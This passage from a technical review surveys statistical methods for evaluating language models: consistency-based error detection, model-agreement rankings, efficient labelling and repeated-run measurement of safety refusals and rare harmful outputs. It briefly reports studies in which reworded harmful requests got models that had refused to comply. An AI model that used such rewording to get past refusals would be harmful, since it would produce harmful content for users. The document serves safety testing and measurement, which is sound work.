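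On four mid-sized models, semantic entropy detected inconsistent errors with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, but consistent errors with an AUROC of only 0.36 to 0.54. The low scores for consistent errors follow largely from their definition. These errors have almost no entropy, while some correct answers have a little, so ranking answers by entropy can be worse than guessing at detecting them.

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested whether reasoning before answering makes errors more repetitive. Qwen3 models can answer with or without written reasoning, so he could compare the two modes with the same model parameters. He ran an 8-billion- and a 32-billion-parameter model eight times per question on five benchmarks and estimated C, the probability that two wrong answers are the same. C was higher with reasoning in all ten comparisons. For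 the smaller model on GPQA Diamond, it was 0.77 with reasoning and 0.65 without.

Some of the increase in C with reasoning could arise because a reasoning model gets different questions wrong. But nine of the ten comparisons had enough questions on which both modes made at least two errors, and on those questions C was still higher with reasoning in all nine. Reasoning also made errors much rarer, with the share of questions on which most answers were wrong falling from 37% to 14% on average.

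By the formula above, a higher C brings answer instability closer to score instability. For example, a question with a pass rate of 0.25 has a score instability of 0.375. Its answer instability is 0.57 if C is 0.65, and 0.50 if C is 0.77. A higher C therefore makes answer instability a better guide to where more runs are useful, but it also makes errors harder to detect from disagreement.

Changing the prompt can reveal errors that repetition doesn't. In *Unanimously Wrong*, a model that gave the same answer every time read retrieved evidence against that answer and then answered again. On the three main medical benchmarks, it changed between 14% and 27% of its wrong answers, compared with 3% to 6% of its correct ones, so this method can find some consistent errors but misses most of them. Telling the model to argue against its answer, without evidence, changed none of the 746 answers tested.

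### Scoring models by agreement with other models

If a model's agreement with itself is a poor measure of accuracy, its agreement with another model may be a better one. In *Poor-Supervised Evaluation for SuperLLM via Mutual Consistency*, Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2024) proved that, under three conditions, ranking models by how often they agree with a reference model gives the same order as ranking them by accuracy. There must be infinitely many questions, the reference model must do better than guessing, and its predictions must be independent of those of the models being compared.

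The case of yes/no questions shows why. Let a be the tested model's accuracy and r the reference model's. If their errors are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = ar + (1 − a)(1 − r) = (1 − r) + a(2r − 1).

A model's rate of agreement with the reference rises with the model's accuracy whenever the reference is right more than half the time. With a reference that is right 80% of the time, a model with 90% accuracy agrees with it on 74% of questions, and a model with 70% accuracy agrees on 62%. The agreement rates rank the two models correctly, but calculating the models' accuracies would require knowing how often the reference is right.

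Shared errors can reverse the models' ranking. Suppose the weaker model misses every question the reference misses. The weaker model and the reference are both right on 70% of questions and both wrong on 20%, so they agree on 90%, and the weaker model appears much better than the stronger one.

Yuan and colleagues found this problem on a set of precalculus questions, where using a single randomly chosen model as the reference gave unstable rankings, some negatively correlated with the true accuracies. Their method, PoEM, uses all the models as references, gives more weight to those that agree most with the rest, drops the weak ones, and repeats until the weights settle. Across three types of task and 16 models, its scores had an average correlation of 0.98 with scores based on labels. Highly correlated scores rise and fall together but can still differ in value, and a high correlation is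 easier to achieve when the models differ widely in ability.

Later methods compare more than final answers. *ReasonerRank* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) requires each response to include an explanation and evidence, and compares responses with a consensus built from the models that seem most reliable. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) scores a model by how much its answer helps another model predict a third model's answer. In *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) use several model judges' choices between pairs of responses to jointly estimate the quality of the tested models and the reliability of the judges. They warn that if the statistical model is wrong, more data can increase confidence in a wrong ranking.

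All of these methods are vulnerable if models tend to make the same mistakes, and there is strong evidence that they do. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 71 models on four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they chose among the wrong options at random. In a second set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies.

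Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the answer key for the others. Weaker models scored too high because they got credit for repeating the key's mistakes. Models more accurate than the key scored too low because they lost marks for correct answers that differed from the key.

Adding more models doesn't remove the problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten model judges. By the standard formula for correlated measurements, they carry about as much information as

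10/(1 + 9 × 0.21) = 3.5

independent judges. With the same correlation, even a thousand judges would be worth fewer than five. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently repeated only 9.6% of Qwen2.5 14B's consistent errors, which seems to conflict with the finding of Kim and colleagues. The two findings can both be true because Tan and colleagues counted all of Qwen's consistent errors, including those on questions that Llama answered correctly, while Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong. A second model can catch many of the first model's errors, but when both models are wrong, their agreement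 is misleading.

Majority votes also work better on easier tasks. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd for Ground Truth Approximation in Content Analysis* (2026) reports that a vote of eleven models came close to human labels on structured classification tasks, although it didn't always beat the best single model. An evaluator has to label some examples from a new task to find out whether a vote works as well there.

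### Using instability to choose which items to label

An evaluator who can label some outputs should first decide whether the aim is to find errors or to estimate accuracy, because the two call for different samples. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Operational Testing for Large Language Models Evaluation*, Asgari, Guerriero and colleagues (2025) compared ways of choosing which 200 of 1,821 texts to label. They tested DistilBERT, a small text classifier, and used its stated confidence instead of repeated runs. A random sample contained about 17 of the classifier's roughly 141 errors, while a sample that favoured low-confidence texts contained about 85. However, plain random sampling was among the best methods for estimating accuracy.

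An evaluator who treated the 520 combinations from Arana and colleagues as one benchmark, labelled only the 99 unstable answers, and assumed the stable ones were right would estimate an accuracy of 88%, when the true figure is 81%. To avoid this error, the evaluator can label a random sample from each group, calculate the accuracy within each, and weight the two results by group size.

Neyman allocation then gives each group labels in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of correctness within it. That product is 421 × 0.29 = 123 for the stable group and 99 × 0.49 = 48 for the unstable one, so 72% of the labels should go to stable answers. Each unstable answer is still about 1.7 times as likely to get a label as each stable one. The variance would be about 30% lower than if the same number of labels were spread at random over the whole set. This calculation uses the true error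 rates, which the evaluator wouldn't know beforehand.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, developed a method of this kind that doesn't need the error rates. It uses a smaller, cheaper model to decide which items to label for the model being tested:

1. Run the cheaper model ten times on every item, and calculate the semantic entropy of its answers and the share that agree with the most common one.
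2. Put all items with zero entropy in one group, and divide the rest into four groups of equal size by entropy.
3. Give each group labels in proportion to its number of items times (√(g(1 − g)) + 0.75), where g is the average agreement in the group.
4. Draw items at random within each group, run the tested model on them, and label the results.
5. Average the scores within each group, and weight each average by the group's share of all items.

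The square root in step 3 stands in for the unknown standard deviation of the tested model's scores. It lies between 0 and 0.5, so adding 0.75 keeps the factor between 0.75 and 1.25. Items in one group can therefore be at most 1.67 times as likely to get a label as items in another. The constant also ensures that the method still checks items on which the cheaper model always gives the same answer.

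The final estimate is unbiased no matter how poor the cheaper model is. Every item in a group has the same chance of selection, so the expected average of the sample is the average of the group. Weighting the groups by size then gives the average over the whole benchmark. This holds only if the evaluator labels at least one item per group and sets the groups and label counts before seeing any labels.

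Liu and colleagues tested the method on four benchmarks with known answers, simulating each evaluation 3,000 times. The table shows how many labels were needed to reach the same mean squared error.

| Benchmark | Cheaper model and tested model | Labels with random sampling | Labels with the method | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux, general knowledge | Qwen-3.5 4B, Qwen-3.5 9B | 200 | 144 | 28% |
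| GPQA Diamond, science | GPT-5.4 Nano, GPT-5.4 | 30 | 22 | 27% |
| MMLU-Pro, harder general knowledge | Qwen-3.5 2B, Qwen-3.5 4B | 340 | 266 | 22% |
| MMBench, questions about images | Qwen-3-VL 2B, Qwen-3-VL 4B | 80 | 68 | 15% |

The average saving was 23%. In a separate test on MMLU-Redux, the method's error averaged 83.7% of random sampling's error. Using the same groups but allocating labels in proportion to group size gave 91.4%, and using the tested model's true standard deviations gave 82.8%. These figures are somewhat noisy. For example, with 100 labels, the method appeared to do better than the version using the true standard deviations (80.7% versus 85.7%).

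In the same study, an older approach did no better than random sampling on any of the four benchmarks, whether it measured uncertainty in the tokens or in the meaning of the answers. This approach gives each item its own probability of selection, based on the cheaper model's uncertainty, and corrects the result with inverse weights like those for sampling without repeats. The cheaper model was often sure of its answer on items where the tested model was not. Those items had a small chance of selection, which makes inverse weights unreliable. Sampling evenly within a few broad groups avoids this problem.

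Liu and colleagues tested the method only on answers that a program could extract and compare. The method also needs a much cheaper model for which roughly the same items are difficult. An evaluator who has already run the tested model several times on every item could instead group the items by how much that model's answers varied. This should be a better guide than another model's variation, but Liu and colleagues didn't test it.

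Once an evaluator knows the correct answer to an item, they can use it to score every run on that item. If an expert must judge the responses instead, each distinct answer needs its own verdict, so an item with five different answers needs five. Extra runs on an item that nobody will label don't improve the accuracy estimate, so after forming the groups, the evaluator should use further runs on the items chosen for labelling.

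A model judge can make a small set of labels go further. The method in *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) has the judge score everything and uses human labels on a random sample to correct the judge's bias. In its simplest form,

estimate = judge's average on the unlabelled items + average of (human score − judge's score) on the labelled items.

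Suppose the judge gives 10,000 unlabelled responses an average of 0.85. On 100 labelled responses, its average is 0.84 and the human average is 0.76, so it scores 0.08 too high. The corrected estimate is 0.85 − 0.08 = 0.77. The method can also give the judge less weight if its scores don't follow the human ones closely. With several judges, *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) finds that it is usually better to use labels to correct the whole panel's scores than to pick out the most accurate judges.

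### What zero, few and full labels permit

The table assumes a consistent scoring rule. "Few labels" means labels on a random sample of items, or on random samples within groups.

| Task | No labels | Few labels | Labels on every item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding where to run again | Possible using answer instability, which is exact for yes/no questions but can waste runs on open-ended ones | As with no labels, but the labelled items show how much of the instability affects the score | Possible using the variance of the scores |
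| Estimating accuracy | Not possible, though the evaluator can limit the run noise and can rank models if their errors are independent | An unbiased estimate with an interval, using 15–28% fewer labels if the groups are well chosen | A pass rate for every item, with only run noise left in the benchmark mean |
| Finding wrong answers | Unstable answers are suspects, but consistent errors stay hidden | The evaluator can confirm some errors and estimate how many stable answers are wrong | Every wrong answer among the runs is visible |

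## Safety evaluations and rare failures

In many safety evaluations, the evaluator sends a model harmful requests and records whether it refuses. A refusal is a pass, so an item's *failure rate* is 1 minus its pass rate. Unlike a rare error in a mathematics test, a safety failure that occurs once in several hundred runs can matter a great deal, because a deployed model may get the same kind of request thousands of times.

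### How often refusals change between runs

In *The Instability of Safety*, first posted in December 2025, Larsen (2026) sent 876 harmful prompts to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each prompt 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A model judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled every response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Between 18% and 28% of prompts got more than one label, depending on the model.

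This measure counts a prompt if its label changes in any run, so the result rises with the number of runs. A prompt that a model refuses 95% of the time would get more than one label in 64% of 20-run tests. On a stricter measure, 7% to 12% of prompts had no label that applied to at least 16 of the 20 responses. When Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal, the average share of prompts whose label changed fell from 25% to 11%.

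Refusals varied more at higher temperatures. Across five runs at temperature 0, between 5% and 12% of prompts were refused in some runs but not others, compared with 13% to 24% at temperature 1. Larsen therefore recommends one run per prompt at temperature 0, three at low temperatures, more at higher ones, and ten if the test mixes temperatures.

These numbers measure how often the most common label in a few runs matched the most common label across all runs. For Llama 3.1 8B, with temperatures mixed, one run matched 92.5% of the time, three runs 95.1% and ten runs 97.8%. The agreement is somewhat inflated because the few runs were part of the full set. A larger limitation is that the most common label doesn't show occasional failures. If a model fails on a prompt 10% of the time, the most common label in three runs will still be a refusal 97% of the time. Larsen's advice is therefore suited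 to finding out what a model usually does rather than how often it fails.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) measures failure rates directly, using fewer prompts and more runs. The method treats each run as an independent trial with a fixed failure rate and estimates that rate as the share of runs that fail. Multiplying the rate by the expected number of uses gives the predicted number of failures.

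Broadwater ran four models, including GPT-4o, 100 times at temperature 0 on each of 90 prompts from 18 risk categories. The table gives failure rates for the two models he reports in most detail. Each row adds another kind of response to the definition of failure.

| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 5.4% | 1.3% | 4.2 |
| Also responses without a clear refusal | 19.5% | 1.7% | 11.4 |
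| Also incoherent text | 19.5% | 7.8% | 2.5 |

In a shallower test with three runs per prompt, the same two models scored 0.978 and 0.989 out of 1. Broadwater concludes that shallow testing hid a large difference in reliability. But extra runs make an average more precise without systematically raising or lowering it. The shallow test's scoring rule gives half a point for an unclear refusal. Applied to the labels from the 100-run test, it gives scores of about 0.88 and 0.92. With 270 responses per model, chance would rarely produce gaps this large between the tests, so they probably differed in something besides the number of runs.

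The predictions also depend on how people use the model. Gemma's 19.5% translates to 19,500 failures in 100,000 uses only if every use resembles these test prompts. Broadwater adds that runs may not be fully independent, because conditions on a server can affect many of them at once. If so, the estimates are less certain than the formula implies.

There is little evidence on newer models. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) asked models to rate the reliability of a pseudo-scientific statement about human populations. GPT-5.1 Chat refused in 6 of 20 runs in one round and 3 of 20 in a later one, and its behaviour varied even at temperature 0. Claude Opus 4.1 refused in all 15 runs through its website but never through the API. Repeating the prompt through only one of these would not have revealed the difference. These results come from a single prompt, so they show that these models' refusals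 can vary but not how often they do.

*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) repeated a larger refusal test at temperature 0. Depending on the model, 12% to 58% of responses were identical from one run to the next, but the verdicts changed in only 1.0% to 4.3% of cases. The changes in the two directions almost cancelled out. None of these studies tested the strongest models of autumn 2026, so those models' refusals could be more or less stable.

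### Rare failures look like stability

Suppose a model fails on a prompt once in 200 runs on average. The chance that ten runs show no failure is 0.995 to the tenth power, or 95%. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the evaluator needs n runs such that

0.995ⁿ = 0.05,

which gives n = 598. For any small failure rate p, the answer is close to 3/p.

| Failure rate | Chance that 10 runs show no failure | Runs for a 95% chance of at least one failure | Expected failures in 100,000 uses |
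|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 35% | 29 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 50 | 82% | 149 | 2,000 |
| 1 in 200 | 95% | 598 | 500 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 2,995 | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.99% | about 300,000 | 1 |

The average failure rate over many prompts is much easier to measure than the rate for a single prompt. If all 500 prompts in a benchmark have a failure rate of 1 in 200, running each one ten times will produce about 25 failures. The evaluator can estimate the average failure rate as 0.5%, with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points, even though about 95% of the prompts will show no failures in their ten runs.

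In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found many rare failures. They gave five open models 313 plainly worded harmful requests, running each once at temperature 0 and 10,000 times at temperature 1.

| Model | Requests with a harmful response in one run | Requests with at least one in 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
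| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of the increase may come from the higher temperature. The number of runs can also change which model looks safer. Llama 3.1 8B initially gave harmful responses to fewer requests than Qwen2.5 7B, but to more after about 1,000 runs per request. An evaluator who gives prompts different numbers of runs therefore shouldn't report the share of prompts that failed at least once.

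A rule that gives more runs to prompts whose runs disagree will give too few to a prompt that fails once in 200 runs. Ten pilot runs of that prompt usually all agree, so its estimated instability is zero. Under the boosting-style update with η = 1, its weight after ten rounds is 1/148 of the weight of a prompt that fails half the time. Knowing the true failure rate would barely help, because the prompt's score instability is only 0.01, so its weight would be about 10% higher than that of a prompt that never fails.

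Neyman allocation is less extreme, but even with perfect information it would give the rarely failing prompt only about a seventh as many runs as the prompt that fails half the time. This is the right division for estimating the average failure rate, but not for finding out whether a particular dangerous request ever succeeds.

### A failure that never varies

At the other extreme, a model can fail on a prompt nearly every time. Kher and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench. Its observed refusal rate was above 95% on 95 of them. But they estimated a 90% probability that the model refused at least one request less than 2% of the time.

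The researchers also used this benchmark to test their greedy method for counting the prompts above a threshold. They measured how many fewer runs the method needed to match the accuracy of running every prompt 50 times.

| Refusal-rate threshold | Runs saved |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 84% |
| 0.6 | 72% |
| 0.7 | 70% |
| 0.8 | 54% |
| 0.9 | Never settled at the same accuracy |
| 0.95 | 0% |

The reason is that it takes more runs to show that a prompt is above a higher threshold. If the evaluator starts by treating all refusal rates as equally likely, 4 refusals in a row leave a probability of less than 5% that the rate is below 0.5. Meeting the same 5% limit takes 13 refusals in a row for a threshold of 0.8 and 58 for 0.95. With a low threshold, the method soon finishes with the 95 safe prompts and can spend the remaining runs on the other five. At 0.95, nearly every prompt needs more than the budget's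 average of 50 runs, so there are no spare runs.

The savings are therefore largest at thresholds too lenient for most safety tests, because a model that refuses a dangerous request 80% of the time still answers it once in five attempts.

At the 0.95 threshold, the greedy method had also tried only 26% of the prompts after 100 runs, enough for uniform repetition to try every prompt once. It needed 400 runs to try them all. An evaluator who stopped early could have missed the worst prompt, which a single run on each prompt would almost certainly have exposed.

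A prompt that almost always fails needs few further runs. If it fails five times in a row, a failure rate below one half is unlikely, because a prompt with such a rate would fail all five runs at most about 3% of the time. But this prompt may be the most important result of the evaluation, and a list of unstable prompts would leave it out. After the pilot, the evaluator should make a separate list of the prompts that failed in every run and read the responses.

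### Keeping rare failures from being neglected

A uniform floor guarantees every prompt some runs, but usually too few to reveal a rare failure. If 20% of 10,000 runs are split evenly among 500 prompts, each prompt gets at least four runs. A failure that occurs once in 200 runs has a 98% chance of not appearing in those four. The floor mainly helps detect failures that are common but didn't happen to occur in the pilot.

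Failure rates from similar prompts can supply some of the missing information. Suppose earlier tests found an average failure rate of 10% in one harm category and 1% in another. The evaluator can represent these rates as Beta(1, 9) and Beta(0.1, 9.9) distributions. If the model then refuses one prompt from each category in all ten runs, the estimated failure rates are 5% and 0.5%. Neyman allocation based on the expected variances would give the first prompt about three times as many later runs as the second, even though both prompts had the same results.

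Two studies suggest that models behave less consistently in some harm categories than in others. In Larsen's data, 89% of 112 copyright-related prompts were unstable, compared with none of 15 prompts about self-harm. These figures are rough, because Larsen assigned the categories by keyword, and his figures for copyright, hacking and misinformation imply more unstable prompts in total than he reports for any model. Heverin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, reworded requests that GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o had refused and coded the new responses by hand. The type of content requested predicted failures better than the type of rewording. For GPT-4.1, the failure rate ranged from 0% for requests for malware code to 24% for one kind of text. Heverin's rates come from reworded prompts, so they can't simply serve as priors for repeated runs of the same prompt.

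Priors also carry a risk because a category with few past failures gets few new runs, so the evaluator may not notice if a new model fails there. Self-harm was the most stable category in Larsen's data, so it would get the fewest runs, which few evaluators would want.

An upper bound on the failure rate treats a lack of evidence as a reason to keep testing. After n runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound is

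1 − 0.05^(1/n),

or about 3/n. It is 26% after 10 runs, 3% after 100 and 0.5% after 600. If the evaluator always runs the prompt with the highest upper bound among those that haven't failed, no prompt can be neglected for long. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that errors in both directions have costs, since an underestimate can miss a real failure and an overestimate can cause a false alarm or send auditing effort to the wrong place. An upper bound accepts the second cost to avoid the first.

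Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, use the two-sided version of this calculation, the Clopper–Pearson interval. They note that its lower end stays at zero until a failure occurs. In one example, they saw no harmful responses to a prompt at temperature 0.7 but four at temperature 1.0, and the interval jumped with each one. An interval for a rare failure can therefore change abruptly late in a test.

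Bounding the failure rate of each prompt separately takes many runs. To show with 95% confidence that one prompt fails less than 1% of the time, the evaluator needs 299 runs without a failure, or 59,800 runs for 200 prompts. If all 200 bounds must hold at once with the same confidence, a simple correction raises the requirement to 826 runs per prompt. To show that the average failure rate is below 1%, the evaluator needs only 299 runs in total, if a prompt is drawn at random for each run and none of the runs fails.

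Severity weights direct runs toward the failures that would do most harm. If s is the severity of a failure on a prompt, the target quantity becomes the average of s × failure rate. The variance formula then contains s²σ² in place of σ², so each prompt's runs should be proportional to

s × σ.

A prompt that fails once in 200 runs has a standard deviation (σ) of 0.07. If runs are allocated in proportion to severity times σ, that prompt with a severity of 100 should get 14 times as many runs as one that fails half the time and has a severity of 1. But if the pilot shows no failures and the evaluator estimates σ as zero, the product is zero whatever the severity. The evaluator should therefore use a prior or an upper bound for σ, and fix the severity weights before seeing any results.

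### Estimating a failure rate or searching for failures

The best way to allocate runs depends on whether the evaluator wants to know how often a model fails or which prompts can make it fail. Estimating the average failure rate takes many runs on prompts whose results vary. In a search for prompts that cause failures, a prompt that has failed needs at most a few more runs to confirm the failure, and the remaining runs should go to prompts that haven't failed yet.

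Suppose a benchmark has 200 prompts, of which 10 fail half the time and 190 fail 1% of the time, and the evaluator can do 2,000 runs. The table compares four ways of using those runs.

| Allocation | Runs on each of the 10 prompts | Runs on each of the 190 prompts | Failing prompts found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform repetition | 10 | 10 | 28 |
| Neyman allocation with known rates | 42 | 8 | 25 |
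| Four pilot runs, then only prompts with mixed results | about 78 for most | 4 for most | 17 |
| Stopping each prompt at its first failure | about 2 | about 10 | 30 |

Neyman allocation estimates the average failure rate with 35% less variance than uniform repetition, but it finds fewer failing prompts. Rerunning only the prompts with mixed results is the worst of the four methods for finding failing prompts, because it uses 1,200 runs on prompts that have already failed.

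The evaluator can improve a search with the same priors as before. If a prompt's failure rate starts as Beta(a, b) and it has had n runs without a failure, the chance that the next run fails is

a/(a + b + n).

A search should next run the prompt with the highest value. With equal priors, this is always the prompt with the fewest runs, so the rule uniformly repeats the prompts that haven't failed. With the two categories above, it would run each prompt in the riskier category 90 times before trying the other category. An evaluator who considers failures in the second category ten times as severe can multiply that category's values by ten, so that both categories start with equal values.

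Stopping at the first failure inflates the observed failure rate, just as repeating a task until the model succeeds inflated the success rate in the earlier example. The evaluator can use the search for failures to choose prompts, then measure their failure rates with new runs.

Measuring a small failure rate p takes even more runs than seeing a single failure. An evaluator needs about 4/p runs to get a standard error of half of p, and about 100/p runs to get a standard error of a tenth of p. If p is 1 in 100,000, that is 400,000 runs and 10 million runs, respectively.

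Several research groups have reduced the number of samples needed by using the model's internals. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They draw responses from an altered version of the model that fails more often, then weight each response by its probability under the real model divided by its probability under the altered one. A failure that is 50 times as likely in the altered model therefore counts as 1/50 of a failure. The same inverse weighting corrects for uneven sampling of items. Their estimates matched those from ordinary runs while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. This comparison is weakest for the rarest failures because the reference was 10,000 ordinary runs. If a failure occurs at a rate of 1 in 10,000, that many runs would contain one on average and none 37% of the time.

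*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples only from the original model, but shifts the budget toward partly written responses that seem likelier to end in a failure. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) measures the rate in settings where failures are more common and extrapolates back to the real model. Of its 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct measurements. With up to about 1,000 labelled runs, plus a scan that needed no labels, the method could estimate rates down to about 1 in 100,000.

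A search can also give a lower bound on the failure rate. Nazeri and colleagues calculate this bound by adding up the probabilities of the distinct harmful responses the search found. The bound holds however the evaluator found the responses, but the true rate can be much higher, because the search may have missed most harmful responses.

All four methods need token probabilities or other internal data from the model. Outside evaluators of closed models often don't have these, so they have to rely on repeated runs.

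### When the judge's errors look like instability

Most of these studies use a judge model to decide whether a response is a refusal, and the judge's errors can look like changes in the tested model. Larsen checked for these errors using responses that were identical word for word. Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same response in all five runs at temperature 0 on 154 prompts, but the judge gave mixed labels on 9 of them. For Llama 3.1 8B, this happened on only 1 of 643 prompts.

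For Qwen, the judge alone therefore caused at least 9 of the 81 flips at temperature 0, and the real number could be much higher. If the same 5.8% rate held for all 876 prompts, the judge would give inconsistent labels on about 51 of them even if the responses never changed. This estimate is rough because prompts with identical responses may be easier or harder to label than the rest. Larsen ran the judge at its default temperature of 1.0, which probably made its labels vary more.

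The share of prompts that flip also depends on the judge. For Llama 3.1 8B, 32% of prompts flipped when Llama 3.1 70B was the judge, compared with 27% when Claude 3.5 Haiku was. The two judges agreed on 89% of the responses that both labelled. When Larsen kept only the responses they agreed on, the share of prompts that flipped fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. The drop doesn't measure the judges' errors exactly, because this filter also removes responses that really are borderline.

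Any rule that adds runs where grades disagree will also add them where the judge makes random errors, so the evaluator should regrade a few stored responses before rerunning an unstable prompt. Kher and colleagues note that without this check, the measured pass rate reflects the judge's behavior as well as the model's.

Judge errors do the most damage when real failures are rare. Suppose a model fails on a prompt 0.5% of the time, and the judge catches 90% of the failures but wrongly flags 1% of the refusals. The recorded failure rate is

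0.005 × 0.9 + 0.995 × 0.01 = 1.4%,

almost three times the true rate, and fewer than a third of the flagged responses are real failures. Over thousands of runs, even tiny error rates matter. If a judge wrongly flagged 1 refusal in 10,000, a prompt that never fails would have a 63% chance of showing at least one "harmful" response in a test like that of Angell and colleagues. Their result for Olmo 3 7B limits how common such errors could have been for that model. Only 17.9% of its requests had any flagged response, so if false alarms were equally likely on every request, the judge made at most about one per 50,000 responses.

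Checking the flagged responses by hand takes little time. In 600 runs of the prompt above, the judge would flag only about nine responses, of which about three would be real failures. This check removes the false alarms but doesn't find the failures that the judge missed. To estimate how many it missed, the evaluator also has to read a random sample of the responses labelled as refusals.
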